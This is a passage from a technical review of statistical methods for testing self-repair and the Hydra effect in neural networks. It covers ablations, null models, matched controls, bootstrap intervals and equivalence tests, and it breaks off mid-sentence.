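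The toy networks show the mismatch exactly. Suppose the answer is "Mary" or "John" equally often, and A writes towards the right name. We can then compare the information that A shares with its partner in the intact network to the partner's redundant part, as calculated by the coalition method.

| Network | Shared information, bits | Redundant part of the partner, logits | Loss made up after removing A, logits |
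|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the surplus network, the partner writes the same name as A, so their outputs share one bit of information. The erasure partner writes against that name, so its output also shares one bit with A's. The backup partner writes nothing while A is intact, and a constant output shares no information with A's. Shared information is therefore at its maximum where the partner never responds to A's ablation, and zero where the partner completely replaces A.

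The coalition method measures the amount of repair in these networks correctly because it removes components and includes the network's response. But its redundant part is an interaction, so the method can't distinguish erasure from backup any better than joint ablation can.

A dormant backup might be easier to detect from its inputs than from its output. The IOI backup heads already attended to the correct name before any ablation. Showing that a head uses this access to the answer after damage still requires ablating the model and measuring what the head then contributes.

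### Ranking heads by synergy

Information decomposition can also cover whole models if researchers look only at pairs. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, ranked the attention heads of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families as follows:

1. Have the model write 100-token responses to prompts on tasks from grammar correction to creative writing, and record the length of each head's output vector at each token.
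2. For each pair of heads, calculate how much their lengths at one token reveal about their lengths at the next.
3. Extract the information that is redundant at both tokens, and the information that is synergistic at both.
4. Average these values over prompts and over all the pairs that include a given head.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late layers. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite among its experts, the specialised feed-forward blocks that the model chooses from for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

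Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then ablated heads or experts one after another. Ablating the most synergistic ones first changed the model's predictions more than a random order did. In this experiment, they did not test an order that started with the most redundant heads. In a separate experiment, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the model on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

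They attribute the small effect of damaging redundant heads to the robustness that redundancy provides. The result fits that explanation, but redundant heads might also matter less for mathematics, or other heads might change to compensate. The experiments measured predictions and accuracy but not the surviving heads, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Depth could also explain the difference in damage. Synergy peaks in the middle layers, so the synergistic and random heads differ in depth as well as in how they interact. Choosing the random heads from the same layers as the synergistic ones would show whether the synergy ranking predicts damage beyond what depth predicts.

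The ranking is also weak evidence about repair because it reflects how strongly heads write, as measured by vector length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length ignores most of what a vector contains. If one head wrote "Mary" and another wrote "John" with lengths that rose and fell together, they would look redundant although neither could replace the other.

### What a claim of emergence needs

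Riedl and Rosas use the ranking study as one of their main examples, and Rosas is an author of both papers. They argue that researchers call systems emergent, or more than the sum of their parts, without an agreed test, so nobody can properly dispute the claim. They propose calling behavior emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

The criterion would make such claims more precise, but the answer can still depend on the redundancy measure. Under the common definition, two heads that each supply a separate bit have one bit of synergy and pass the test, even though their contributions only add. Riedl and Rosas expect researchers to justify their choice of components, outcome, timescale and redundancy measure, and to show that the conclusion holds under reasonable alternatives.

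They also consider the objection that simpler quantities, such as mutual information or O-information, would be enough. They reply that researchers can keep using these as long as they recognise which kinds of information each one combines. The argument also applies to the Hydra effect, another name that covers several different events. But synergy isn't the quantity to look for there, because in both the surplus and backup networks one component is enough for the answer, so neither network requires information that exists only in a combination.

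Riedl and Rosas caution that synergy in recorded activity doesn't show what would happen under an intervention, and that a complicated statistical relationship among many components doesn't imply an equally complicated mechanism. They recommend ablation or another experimental change before drawing conclusions about causes or mechanisms.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

An erasing partner shares information with the component it opposes, and the direction of its output shows the opposition. Patrawala and colleagues compared the output directions of whole layers, using cosine similarity on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In the five model families with the effect, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. MLPs contributed more to the opposition than attention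 did.

The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible at 21%, then strengthened and spread to more layers.

The stricter of the paper's two null models compares one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token, which preserves each layer's preferred directions. These similarities had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The paper puts a typical correction three standard deviations from the mean, but that is the distance to the −0.1 cut-off. The average correction, at −0.2, is about six standard deviations away.

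When the null pairs the first layer on one token with the second layer on a different token, the layers no longer process the same text and the second no longer receives the first one's output. Opposition stronger than under this null could therefore arise because both layers respond to the same earlier information in opposite directions, even if the second does not respond to the first.

Patrawala and colleagues tested for direct dependence by changing only the next layer's input. They scaled the previous layer's contribution to that input in steps, from zero to double its normal size, and measured the direction of the next layer's output. The opposition grew almost linearly with the contribution. A shared cause can't explain this, since everything earlier in the model stayed the same. The opposition began to weaken when they scaled the contribution much further, as most responses did when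 Ahmad and colleagues increased the dose beyond a full swap.

When Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution entirely, the similarity became positive in many cases, most strongly in early layers, meaning that the next layer wrote partly in the direction the missing contribution would have taken. Release alone would raise the similarity only to zero, so a positive value looks more like replacement, which, like a backup, would require another source of the missing information. But they warn that full removal creates states that never occur in normal use, and that the compensation may be unrelated to the opposition. Similarity to a missing vector also does not show that the model recovers the right answer, which would require measuring the margin.

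The next layer's opposition varies by direction. Patrawala and colleagues approximated its response to small changes in the directions where the previous layer wrote most strongly. The response was about −1 for some changes, which cancels them completely, and about +0.5 for others, which reinforces them. Ablating a layer should therefore remove the next layer's opposition in some directions and its reinforcement in others, so the average similarity can't be used to predict whether ablation will strengthen or weaken the answer.

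GPT-2 and the Phi models showed no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers. Yet GPT-2 small repairs itself on IOI, and much of that repair comes from heads that stop suppressing the answer. This release from suppression therefore doesn't require opposition between whole layers, and the absence of such opposition is little help in predicting what individual heads will do after an ablation.

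## Comparisons with null models

The term "self-repair" fits almost any recovery after an ablation, whether another component stops counteracting the ablated one, a backup becomes active or normalisation changes. Rushing and Nanda use "downstream breakage" for cases where an ablation does more damage than the lost direct effect accounts for. No result could contradict the label "self-repair", so applying it adds nothing to the measurement.

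Even an untrained network with random weights should show some self-repair. Its components write in nearly unrelated directions, so removing any one of them slightly shortens the final residual stream. The final normalization then scales up what remains, which restores part of the top-ranked token's logit.

The narrow sense of "the Hydra effect" rules out more possible results. But some surviving heads will contribute more after almost any disturbance, and researchers can always call those heads "backups".

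A null model makes a prediction that can turn out wrong. Suppose the claim is that the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The null model is that they respond to any equally harmful ablation, so removing three other heads should produce just as strong a response if it does as much damage. The claim is supported only if the backup heads respond less strongly to that ablation.

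### Objections to relying on null models

Labels help with discovery. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by looking at what had changed, without a null model, and the name "Hydra effect" later helped other researchers know what to look for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts exploratory work from its recommendations. The exemption ends once a paper presents the hypothesis as a finding, because the hypothesis then needs to be tested on data that was not used to form it.

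A researcher can also choose a null model that is easy to beat, but readers can see what it held constant and propose a harder one. That is harder to do when a paper offers only a label, because the alternative is unstated.

Statistics can apply to a trained network even though it gives the same output every time it processes the same prompt, because claims about a head usually concern a task, and researchers test only a sample of the task's possible prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a component's measured importance also depends on the corrupted prompt that supplies the replacement values. They therefore treat importance as a random variable.

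The control can also be chosen at random. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and a definite share of them would produce a result as large as the name movers do. Testing a random sample of the sets gives an estimate of that share, even though the network itself is fixed.

A statistical test supports conclusions only about what the researchers varied. Gong and colleagues say their significance tests measure variation across prompts within one model, so a small p-value from those tests is no evidence that other models or circuits behave the same way.

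### A p-value from randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised versions of it. Each run gives a score, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the network's activations. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real result as one of the possible draws, so p can never be zero. If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real score, p = 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099. The false-positive rate stays below the chosen threshold for any number of networks, and using more only allows smaller p-values.

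The paper lists several ways to randomise:

- Redrawing all the weights tests whether training matters at all.
- Redrawing the weights of one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- Rotating a layer's activations at random preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but breaks their alignment with what later layers read.
- Using a partly trained version of the model tests whether the result depends on the later part of training.
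- Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between inputs and right answers.

In one experiment, linear classifiers predicted from BERT's activations whether film reviews were positive. Classifiers on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. Much of the information was already in the encoding of each word and was still there after passing through random layers.

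A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The encodings of the place names alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions. With 100 random versions, the p-value could not go below 0.0099, so it should be reported with an effect size.

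A network with all its weights randomly redrawn would be a poor null model for backup heads, because it can't do the IOI task and has no name movers to ablate. Testing more specific claims requires a null model that keeps the trained network and randomises the intervention.

### Which claim each null model tests

| Null model | What stays the same | What a result beyond it supports |
|---|---|---|
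| Random weights | Architecture and inputs | Training produced the effect |
| Random heads | Trained network, number of heads removed | The chosen heads matter more than others |
| Size-matched noise | Size and place of the disturbance | The content of the component matters |
| Shuffled prompts | Each component's usual outputs | The effect depends on outputs from the same text |
| Matched primary sets | Damage and depth | The response depends on which heads are lost |
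| Random directions | Number of directions removed | The chosen directions matter more than others |

The null model that Patrawala and colleagues used for neighbouring layers, which pairs outputs from different tokens, belongs in the fourth row.

Beating a null model rules out only that model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1 and feed an OR gate. A circuit containing A, B or both reproduces every output, so all three would easily beat a random circuit. To separate them, researchers have to intervene on single components. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which rules out the circuit containing only B because it predicts no change. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit containing only A.

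Either erasure or backup would justify rejecting a null model in which later components never respond to the ablation, so rejecting that model doesn't show which one occurred. The null model has to represent the rival explanation that matters for the claim.

### Size-matched noise in image classifiers

Kousar and Zia studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. They removed each block by mean ablation and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. They then repeated the test with ten shuffled versions of the change each ablation made.

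In the smallest model, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the shuffled changes lowered it by 1.29 points on average. This suggests that the model is sensitive to any disturbance of that size at that point, whereas a standard analysis would have ranked the ablated block as the most important.

Across the model's 12 blocks, real ablations did 0.016 points less damage than shuffled ones on average, with a 90% interval from 0.044 less to 0.016 more. Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat differences within 0.10 points as negligible. The whole interval lies within that range, which is evidence that any average difference is negligible. Failing to find a difference would not show this by itself.

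The same test did detect effects of content in two classifiers without Mamba blocks. Real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions in DeiT-Small, and by up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. The contrast is partly because ablating MambaVision's blocks does little damage, an average of 0.34 points compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to total damage, the effect of content was 0.20 in MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small, so MambaVision resembles Swin-T on this measure.

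Shuffling can also create an unusually harsh disturbance, because it can move large values into channels that normally carry small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled changes caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second null model that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels but keeps their magnitudes. For MambaVision, it led to the same conclusion.

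### How the choice of null model changed a result

Kousar and Zia also removed all the blocks of one type together. For comparison, they shuffled the change in each block, either differently in every block or in the same way throughout a stage of the network. Using the same shuffle preserves the alignment between changes, which matters because aligned changes add up in the residual stream. The table gives the smallest model's loss of accuracy in percentage points. The sums were calculated from the results for single blocks.

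| Intervention | Mamba blocks, sum of single losses | Mamba blocks, joint loss | Attention blocks, sum of single losses | Attention blocks, joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ablation | 1.06 | 3.90 | 2.96 | 20.58 |
| Different shuffles | 1.11 | 1.27 | 3.09 | 4.22 |
| Same shuffle | 1.11 | 1.80 | 3.09 | 7.81 |

The real joint losses are 3.7 and 7.0 times the sums of the single-block losses, compared with 1.6 and 2.5 times for the aligned null model. Content therefore matters much more for whole groups than for single blocks, and this held in all three sizes of MambaVision.

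For pairs of blocks, the conclusion depended on the null model. In the four attention pairs with the strongest interactions, the joint loss exceeded the sum of the individual losses by 0.49 to 2.16 points. With different shuffles, this excess was at most 0.29, so all four pairs seemed to have a content-specific interaction. With the same shuffle, the excess was 0.40 to 1.32, and only one pair exceeded the null model significantly.

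Kousar and Zia describe the group result as compensation. As with other non-additive losses, though, showing repair would also require measuring the surviving blocks.

### Sixteen wrong primary sets

Conditional co-ablation ranked the documented backups near the top when the primary set was the three name movers. To test whether this depended on removing the name movers in particular, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in the predictions, and average depth.

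They then ranked the heads again on two new samples of prompts. With the wrong sets removed, the AUC for finding the documented backups averaged 0.397 (± 0.133) and 0.405 (± 0.129). With the name movers removed, it was 0.944 and 0.934. The wrong sets also show that when the removed heads are unrelated to the backups, this procedure does not give the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

The mean and standard deviation limit how high any of the 16 values can be. On the first sample, no value can exceed 0.397 + 0.133 × √15, or about 0.91, and the limit on the second is about the same. The name movers must therefore rank first of 17 on both, and the p-value from their rank is

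p = (1 + 0) / (16 + 1) = 0.059

The p-value of 0.059 misses the usual threshold of 0.05, although the gap is about four standard deviations. That p-value is the smallest that 16 controls can give, so even an AUC of 1 wouldn't lower it. A p-value calculated from the four standard deviations would be far smaller, but it would assume a shape for the distribution that 16 values can't confirm. The second sample of prompts doesn't help either, because it uses the same 16 controls.

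A p-value of 0.05 would take 19 controls, and 0.01 would take 99. Gong and colleagues had thousands of other sets to choose from, but each extra one would have matched the name movers less closely. The p-value of 0.059 reflects the number of controls and is no reason to doubt the size of the difference.

In a separate test, they shuffled the backup-head labels 10,000 times. No shuffle reached the real AUC, so p was below 0.0001. This shows that the ranking is related to the documented list of backup heads, but it doesn't test whether the result depends on removing the name movers.

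### Are the matched sets exchangeable with the real one?

The rank p-value is exact only if the 17 sets are exchangeable, meaning that each is equally likely to rank first under the null hypothesis. Matching makes the sets more alike but doesn't guarantee exchangeability, and there are two reasons to doubt it here.

The first problem is that Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which is the same intervention the comparison tests. Suppose that removing any three heads made a different, arbitrary group of heads contribute more. The group that responded to removing the name movers would be labelled as backups, and removing the name movers again would produce the same response. Removing the name movers would then increase the backups' contributions more than removing any of the wrong sets, even if the backups had no special role.

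Researchers could instead score the 16 wrong sets against Gong and colleagues' second list of backups, which avoids this problem because it was built from the intact model alone. They could also make a separate list for each wrong set using one sample of prompts and test it on another. If those lists were as easy to recover as the documented one, the result would not be specific to the name movers.

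The other doubt is that the sets were matched on effects measured after any repair, which is when both the damage and the change in predictions are measured. The name movers directly supplied 2.52 logits, but removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28 because of the repair. A random set that causes the same damage may have supplied little more than 0.28 logits, leaving almost nothing to repair. The comparison therefore shows that equal final damage isn't enough to reveal the backups, but leaves open whether any loss of about 2.5 logits would reveal them.

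Matching the sets on the direct contribution lost through ablation would be a better test, although GPT-2 small may not have another set of three heads that contributes as much.

Results for other parts of the IOI circuit suggest that specificity is a matter of degree. Removing the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name gave an AUC of 0.688, well above the average for the matched sets, while removing the induction heads gave 0.359. The heads that turn attention away from the repeated name help direct the name movers, so removing them probably disturbs some of the same later heads as removing the name movers does.

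### Random heads in a model of gene activity

A comparison with random heads can also undermine the label given to a set of heads. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their attention recovered known links between regulatory genes and their targets. The highest-ranked heads would be natural candidates for the label "regulatory circuit".

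The outcome was how well attention predicted which genes change their activity when experimenters suppress another gene. The measure was again an AUC.

| Heads removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 highest-ranked | 0.704 |
| 10 highest-ranked | 0.704 |
| 20 highest-ranked | 0.703 |
| 50 highest-ranked | 0.701 |
| 20 random | 0.697 |

Removing the highest-ranked regulatory heads never caused a statistically significant loss, while removing 20 random heads did (p < 10⁻⁸). The comparison gives no sign that the regulatory heads were more important than other heads to begin with. Without the random heads, one might have concluded that the regulatory heads were important but that others had compensated for them.

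However, the difference of 0.007 is small. The p-value accounts for variation across 280 gene experiments, but not for how much the result would change with another random choice of heads.

Depth may also explain the difference. The baseline of 0.704 is the figure for attention in layer 13, and removing all the heads in layer 14 left it exactly unchanged. If Kendiukhov measured the outcome in layer 13, later layers couldn't affect it. The regulatory signal was strongest in late layers, so many of the highest-ranked heads may have been too late to affect the outcome, while most random heads would have been early enough. A fair comparison would draw the random heads from the same layers as the highest-ranked ones.

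Kendiukhov calls the pattern "distributed redundancy", but removing the highest-ranked heads would also have little effect if the model didn't use them for this prediction. The experiment didn't test whether other heads could supply the same information, so the term, like "Hydra effect", implies more than was measured.

### Random directions and spare copies

Some researchers remove a direction in the residual stream instead of a whole component. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable from the activations, then delete the direction it uses. If the model still performs well, they may conclude that it doesn't need the variable.

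In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this reasoning on small models that had to track a changing state. In one task, Parity, the model reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. Deleting the probe's direction barely affected performance. But a new probe trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the first, so the deletion hadn't removed the information.

Jiang explains this with a layer that stores the same variable y in two coordinates, as (y, y). Deleting the first leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. If the rest of the model also reads the second coordinate, the deletion does no damage. The new probe reads the same layer, before any later component can respond, so it finds redundancy that was already there, not self-repair.

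Jiang tried to remove the information more completely by repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction until new probes did no better than chance or the procedure reached a limit. Deleting many directions itself harms performance, so Jiang compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. A loss of 1 in the table means performance fell to chance.

| Task for the transformer | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
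|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | about 96 of 128 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Combining permutations | about 96 of 128 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Bracket depth | 32 of 128 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Bracket depth | 100 of 128 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

On the first two tasks, deleting the probe directions removed 78% to 98% of performance above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random directions never removed more than 4%. The models did depend on the information, although deleting a single direction had suggested otherwise.

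In the bracket task, the value of a random control depends on how many directions are deleted. Deleting 100 random directions removes over half the performance, so a loss of 0.932 is weaker evidence than it looks. Deleting 32 random directions causes only a small loss, which makes the comparison much clearer.

Jiang also tested whether deleting single probe directions did damage merely because activations vary a lot along them. Deleting random directions with similar variance caused losses of at most 0.004, so the amount of variance removed can't explain cases where deleting a probe direction did more damage than that.

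### Early tests of whole circuits

Researchers had already applied hypothesis tests to whole circuits, meaning sets of components and the connections between them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
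- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of the rest of the model should be unrelated to those of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

Two hand-coded circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, one for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years, failed all three tests.

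In Shi and colleagues' equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes when the test finds no significant problem. A small sample or an insensitive test would make passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit. Kousar and Zia's equivalence test instead requires evidence of equivalence to pass, so a noisy experiment would fail because it would give a wide interval.

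A failed independence test shows that the rest of the model still carries information about the task after the circuit is removed. That information could have been there before the removal, so the result doesn't establish self-repair either.

Shi and colleagues also used looser tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats no more than 90% of random circuits, and to reject it at the 5% level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI circuit failed the strict tests, but it reproduced the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

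This standard would be harder to meet than the rank test if applied to the 16 wrong primary sets. If the name movers beat only 90% of comparable sets, they would still beat all 16 with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. Rejecting that possibility at the 5% level would take at least 29 controls, even if the name movers beat every one.

Damage from ablation was an unreliable measure in these tests. When Shi and colleagues ablated connections by substituting values from a corrupted prompt, ablating the whole model did less damage on the IOI task than ablating only the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

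### How much circuits vary between samples

The 2024 tests took each circuit as given, but Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuit changes when researchers repeat the search. They first computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half its mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

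They then searched for circuits in three models on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The average was 0.790 with new data from a similar source and 0.799 with reworded prompts.

The method of analysis could matter even more than the data. In one Llama model, changing how the search combined scores across prompts and which replacement values it used reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets before calling a circuit stable.

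The same check could be applied to a list of backup heads. Wang and colleagues' list of eight depended on an arbitrary threshold, so another sample of prompts might have given a slightly different list. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight highest-scoring heads were fairly stable, with an average overlap of 0.85 across four samples of prompts, but only half of those heads were on the documented list.

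A stable effect still has to be compared with a null model, because an artefact, such as the rescaling that follows zero ablation, can be just as reproducible as a real mechanism.

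## Combining the tests to tell the Hydra effect from its rivals

No single test rules out every rival explanation. Joint ablation and freezing can each give a positive result for either a backup or a released counterforce, and a head's contribution can grow without affecting the answer much. Applying all the tests to the same components and prompts can rule out these alternatives. The sequence below combines steps from several studies, none of which ran all of it.

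The closest published template is an eight-step checklist from Kousar and Zia for judging ablations. They applied it to the MambaVision block whose removal reduced accuracy the most. The p-value for that loss was below 10⁻³⁸, but shuffled changes of the same size did at least as much damage. The p-value ruled out only the hypothesis that removing the block has no effect. The checklist doesn't cover how the remaining blocks respond, so a test for the Hydra effect needs further steps.

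### Decisions before the main experiment

Researchers should first write down the competing hypotheses and what evidence would count against each. If an answer survives an ablation, the hypotheses are spare capacity, weaker opposition from another component, new support from another component, and rescaling by normalisation. Researchers should also choose the measure in advance. The average logit margin is the best choice, because accuracy can stay perfect whether or not anything compensates.

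Measures can disagree, so a team that tries several can report whichever suits its claim. In one MambaVision block, the real ablation reduced accuracy more than the shuffled one did, but reduced the log-probability of the right class less. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a small image classifier with a simplified version while swapping internal values between images. When the swaps affected about half the values, agreement between the two models was 0.674 on one measure and 0.578 on another, and the uncertainty intervals did not overlap. With milder swaps, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

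For the IOI task, Asiaee limits a recovery score to between 0 and 1. A study of self-repair should not limit damage this way, because ablation sometimes raises the margin. Counting those cases as zero damage would make the average damage too high and hide overcompensation.

The next step is to choose the components on one set of prompts and measure them on another, so that chance results don't count as evidence. Ahmad and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their units from the weights alone. When overlap between the two sets is unavoidable, researchers can check its effect afterwards. Kousar and Zia calculated replacement averages from 256 of their test images. When they rescored on images they hadn't used for the averages, no effect moved by more than 0.024 percentage points.

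### Is there a response specific to this loss?

The first measurement should hold normalisation fixed. Researchers record the normalisation values at every layer of the intact model and reuse them after the ablation, so that a candidate's contribution can't grow through rescaling. They can check the code by reusing the values in an undamaged run, which should change nothing. When Gong and colleagues did this, they recovered the original logits to within 0.001.

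If the candidate still contributes more, the response should be compared with matched controls, which are other sets of components at a similar depth that directly contributed a similar amount to the answer. Components before the ablated one are a useful extra control because they can't respond to its loss, so any apparent response there must come from the method. Ahmad and colleagues included such components in their tests.

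A single random control can mislead. With one shuffle each, three blocks of the largest MambaVision model seemed to do 0.12 to 0.14 points more damage than their controls. With ten shuffles, the differences shrank to 0.00 to 0.09 points. For the first block of Swin-T, the difference fell from 1.65 points to 0.32.

An inaccurate primary set can also make a real backup response harder to detect. Gong and colleagues added unrelated heads to the three name movers before searching for backups. The AUC for finding the documented backups fell from 0.94 with no unrelated heads to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. Leaving out name movers did less harm, since removing only one of the three still gave 0.94. A team unsure of its primary set should start with the few components it is surest of.

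### What kind of response is it?

Researchers can now remove the primary set alone, the candidate alone, and both together, then calculate the interaction between the two with an uncertainty interval. An interval entirely above zero shows that the candidate matters more once the primary set is gone. Gong and colleagues gave no interval for the interaction between the name movers and their backups.

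The same runs show the candidate's support for the answer before and after the loss. For a Hydra effect, this support must be positive after the loss and larger than it was before. If the support has only risen from negative to zero, the interaction comes from release.

Shrinking the primary set's output by different amounts then shows whether a backup responds gradually or suddenly on individual prompts. Researchers should do this both for the whole output and for only the part that favours one answer, because a backup may respond to a more general signal.

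Freezing comes last because its result is hard to interpret until researchers know whether the candidate supports or opposes the answer. If freezing the candidate hardly lowers the margin, they should repeat the test with other responding components frozen too, since these may make up for the candidate's missing response.

### What counts as an independent observation

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens. This describes the average behavior of Pythia-1B precisely, but it does not amount to a million replications of self-repair. Tokens from the same document share a topic and style, so they carry less information than tokens from separate documents. If N tokens come from documents of m tokens each, and results within a document have a correlation of r, the effective number of observations is roughly

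N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

For a million tokens in documents of 1,000, even a correlation of 0.01 reduces this to about 91,000.

The larger problem is that all the tokens pass through the same weights. Suppose a study tests M models on n independent prompts each. The squared standard error of its estimate for models in general is

(variance between models) / M + (variance between prompts) / (M × n)

Testing more prompts reduces only the error due to variation between prompts. Suppose repair has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits between models and 2 logits between prompts. Testing a million prompts in one model estimates average repair across models with a standard error of 0.30, while testing 1,000 prompts in each of five models gives 0.14. Rushing and Nanda's tests on other model families are therefore better evidence that self-repair is widespread than the million tokens they used.

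The right unit depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit that must vary |
|---|---|
| This model repairs this head on this task | Prompts, including different templates |
| Backup heads in this model share a property | Heads |
| This architecture and training data produce backups | Training runs with different random seeds |
| Language models in general repair themselves | Separately trained models from different families |

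Heads are imperfect statistical units because they train together and affect one another, but uncertainty estimated across heads can differ greatly from uncertainty estimated across prompts. Gong and colleagues' AUC of 0.941 had a standard deviation of 0.004 across four samples of prompts. A 95% interval based on the scores of individual heads was much wider, from 0.885 to 0.986, because there are only eight documented backup heads.

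When observations come in groups, the analysis should resample the groups. For their twelve cases outside the main backup test, Gong and colleagues resampled the primary sets first, then the templates within each set. Treating the cases as independent would have ignored how much the results depend on which primary set they removed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four separately trained models for a link between a unit's weights and the strength of its response. Each model reached p ≤ 0.01 separately. This is more informative than the combined p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, because one model alone can make a combined p-value tiny.

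### Intervals and many comparisons

Easy prompts have large margins under every condition, and hard prompts have small ones. Comparing conditions on the same prompts removes much of this variation. A paired bootstrap does this as follows:

1. Run every condition on every prompt.
2. Draw a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeping all the margins for a prompt together.
3. Calculate the interaction, or whatever effect is of interest, on the new sample.
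4. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Random controls add their own uncertainty. When Kousar and Zia accounted for it, their interval for the smallest MambaVision model widened by 4%, and their intervals for single blocks widened by at most 11%.

Testing all 141 heads at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives even if no head responded. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.00035. The Holm correction is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/141, the next with 0.05/140, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Kousar and Zia used the Holm correction on all 66 pairs of blocks in a model and found nine significant interactions, none of them among the 36 pairs that mixed attention and Mamba blocks.

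Researchers searching for candidates can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Ahmad and colleagues set this rate at 5%, so a few of their 68 responding units may be false positives.

These corrections increase the number of controls a study needs. With one candidate, a rank test can reach p = 0.05 against 19 matched sets, but meeting the corrected threshold takes 59 sets for three candidates and 2,819 for 141. This is another reason to narrow the list on separate prompts first.

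### Showing that there is no repair

A small or noisy study may miss real repair, so a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that repair is absent. For an equivalence test, researchers first define how much repair would be negligible, for example 10% of the lost direct contribution. They can claim that there is practically no repair only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the repair lies within that margin on either side of zero. The level is 90% because the equivalence test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.

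The margin needs a justification. Kousar and Zia justified a margin of 0.10 percentage points partly by noting that results from different shuffles of the same block typically varied by about half that much. In the largest MambaVision model, the average effect of content had a 90% interval from 0.016 to 0.058 points. This interval excludes zero but lies within the margin, so the effect is probably real but negligible by their standard.

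A fixed margin is easier to meet when the damage is small. Kousar and Zia added a second margin relative to total damage, but they set it after the main analysis and ask readers to treat it as descriptive. Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. In Swin-T, the average effect of content was only 0.07 points, but single blocks had effects of up to 1.25 points. A claim that a model doesn't repair itself should therefore hold for individual components and types of prompt, not only on average.

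### Checking the results while the experiment runs

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one planned sample size. If a team checks after every hundred prompts and stops once the interval excludes zero, each check adds another chance of a false positive. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which give an interval after every prompt. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the team can stop after any prompt.

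The simplest version applies to scores between 0 and 1. After n prompts, the interval extends on either side of the average by

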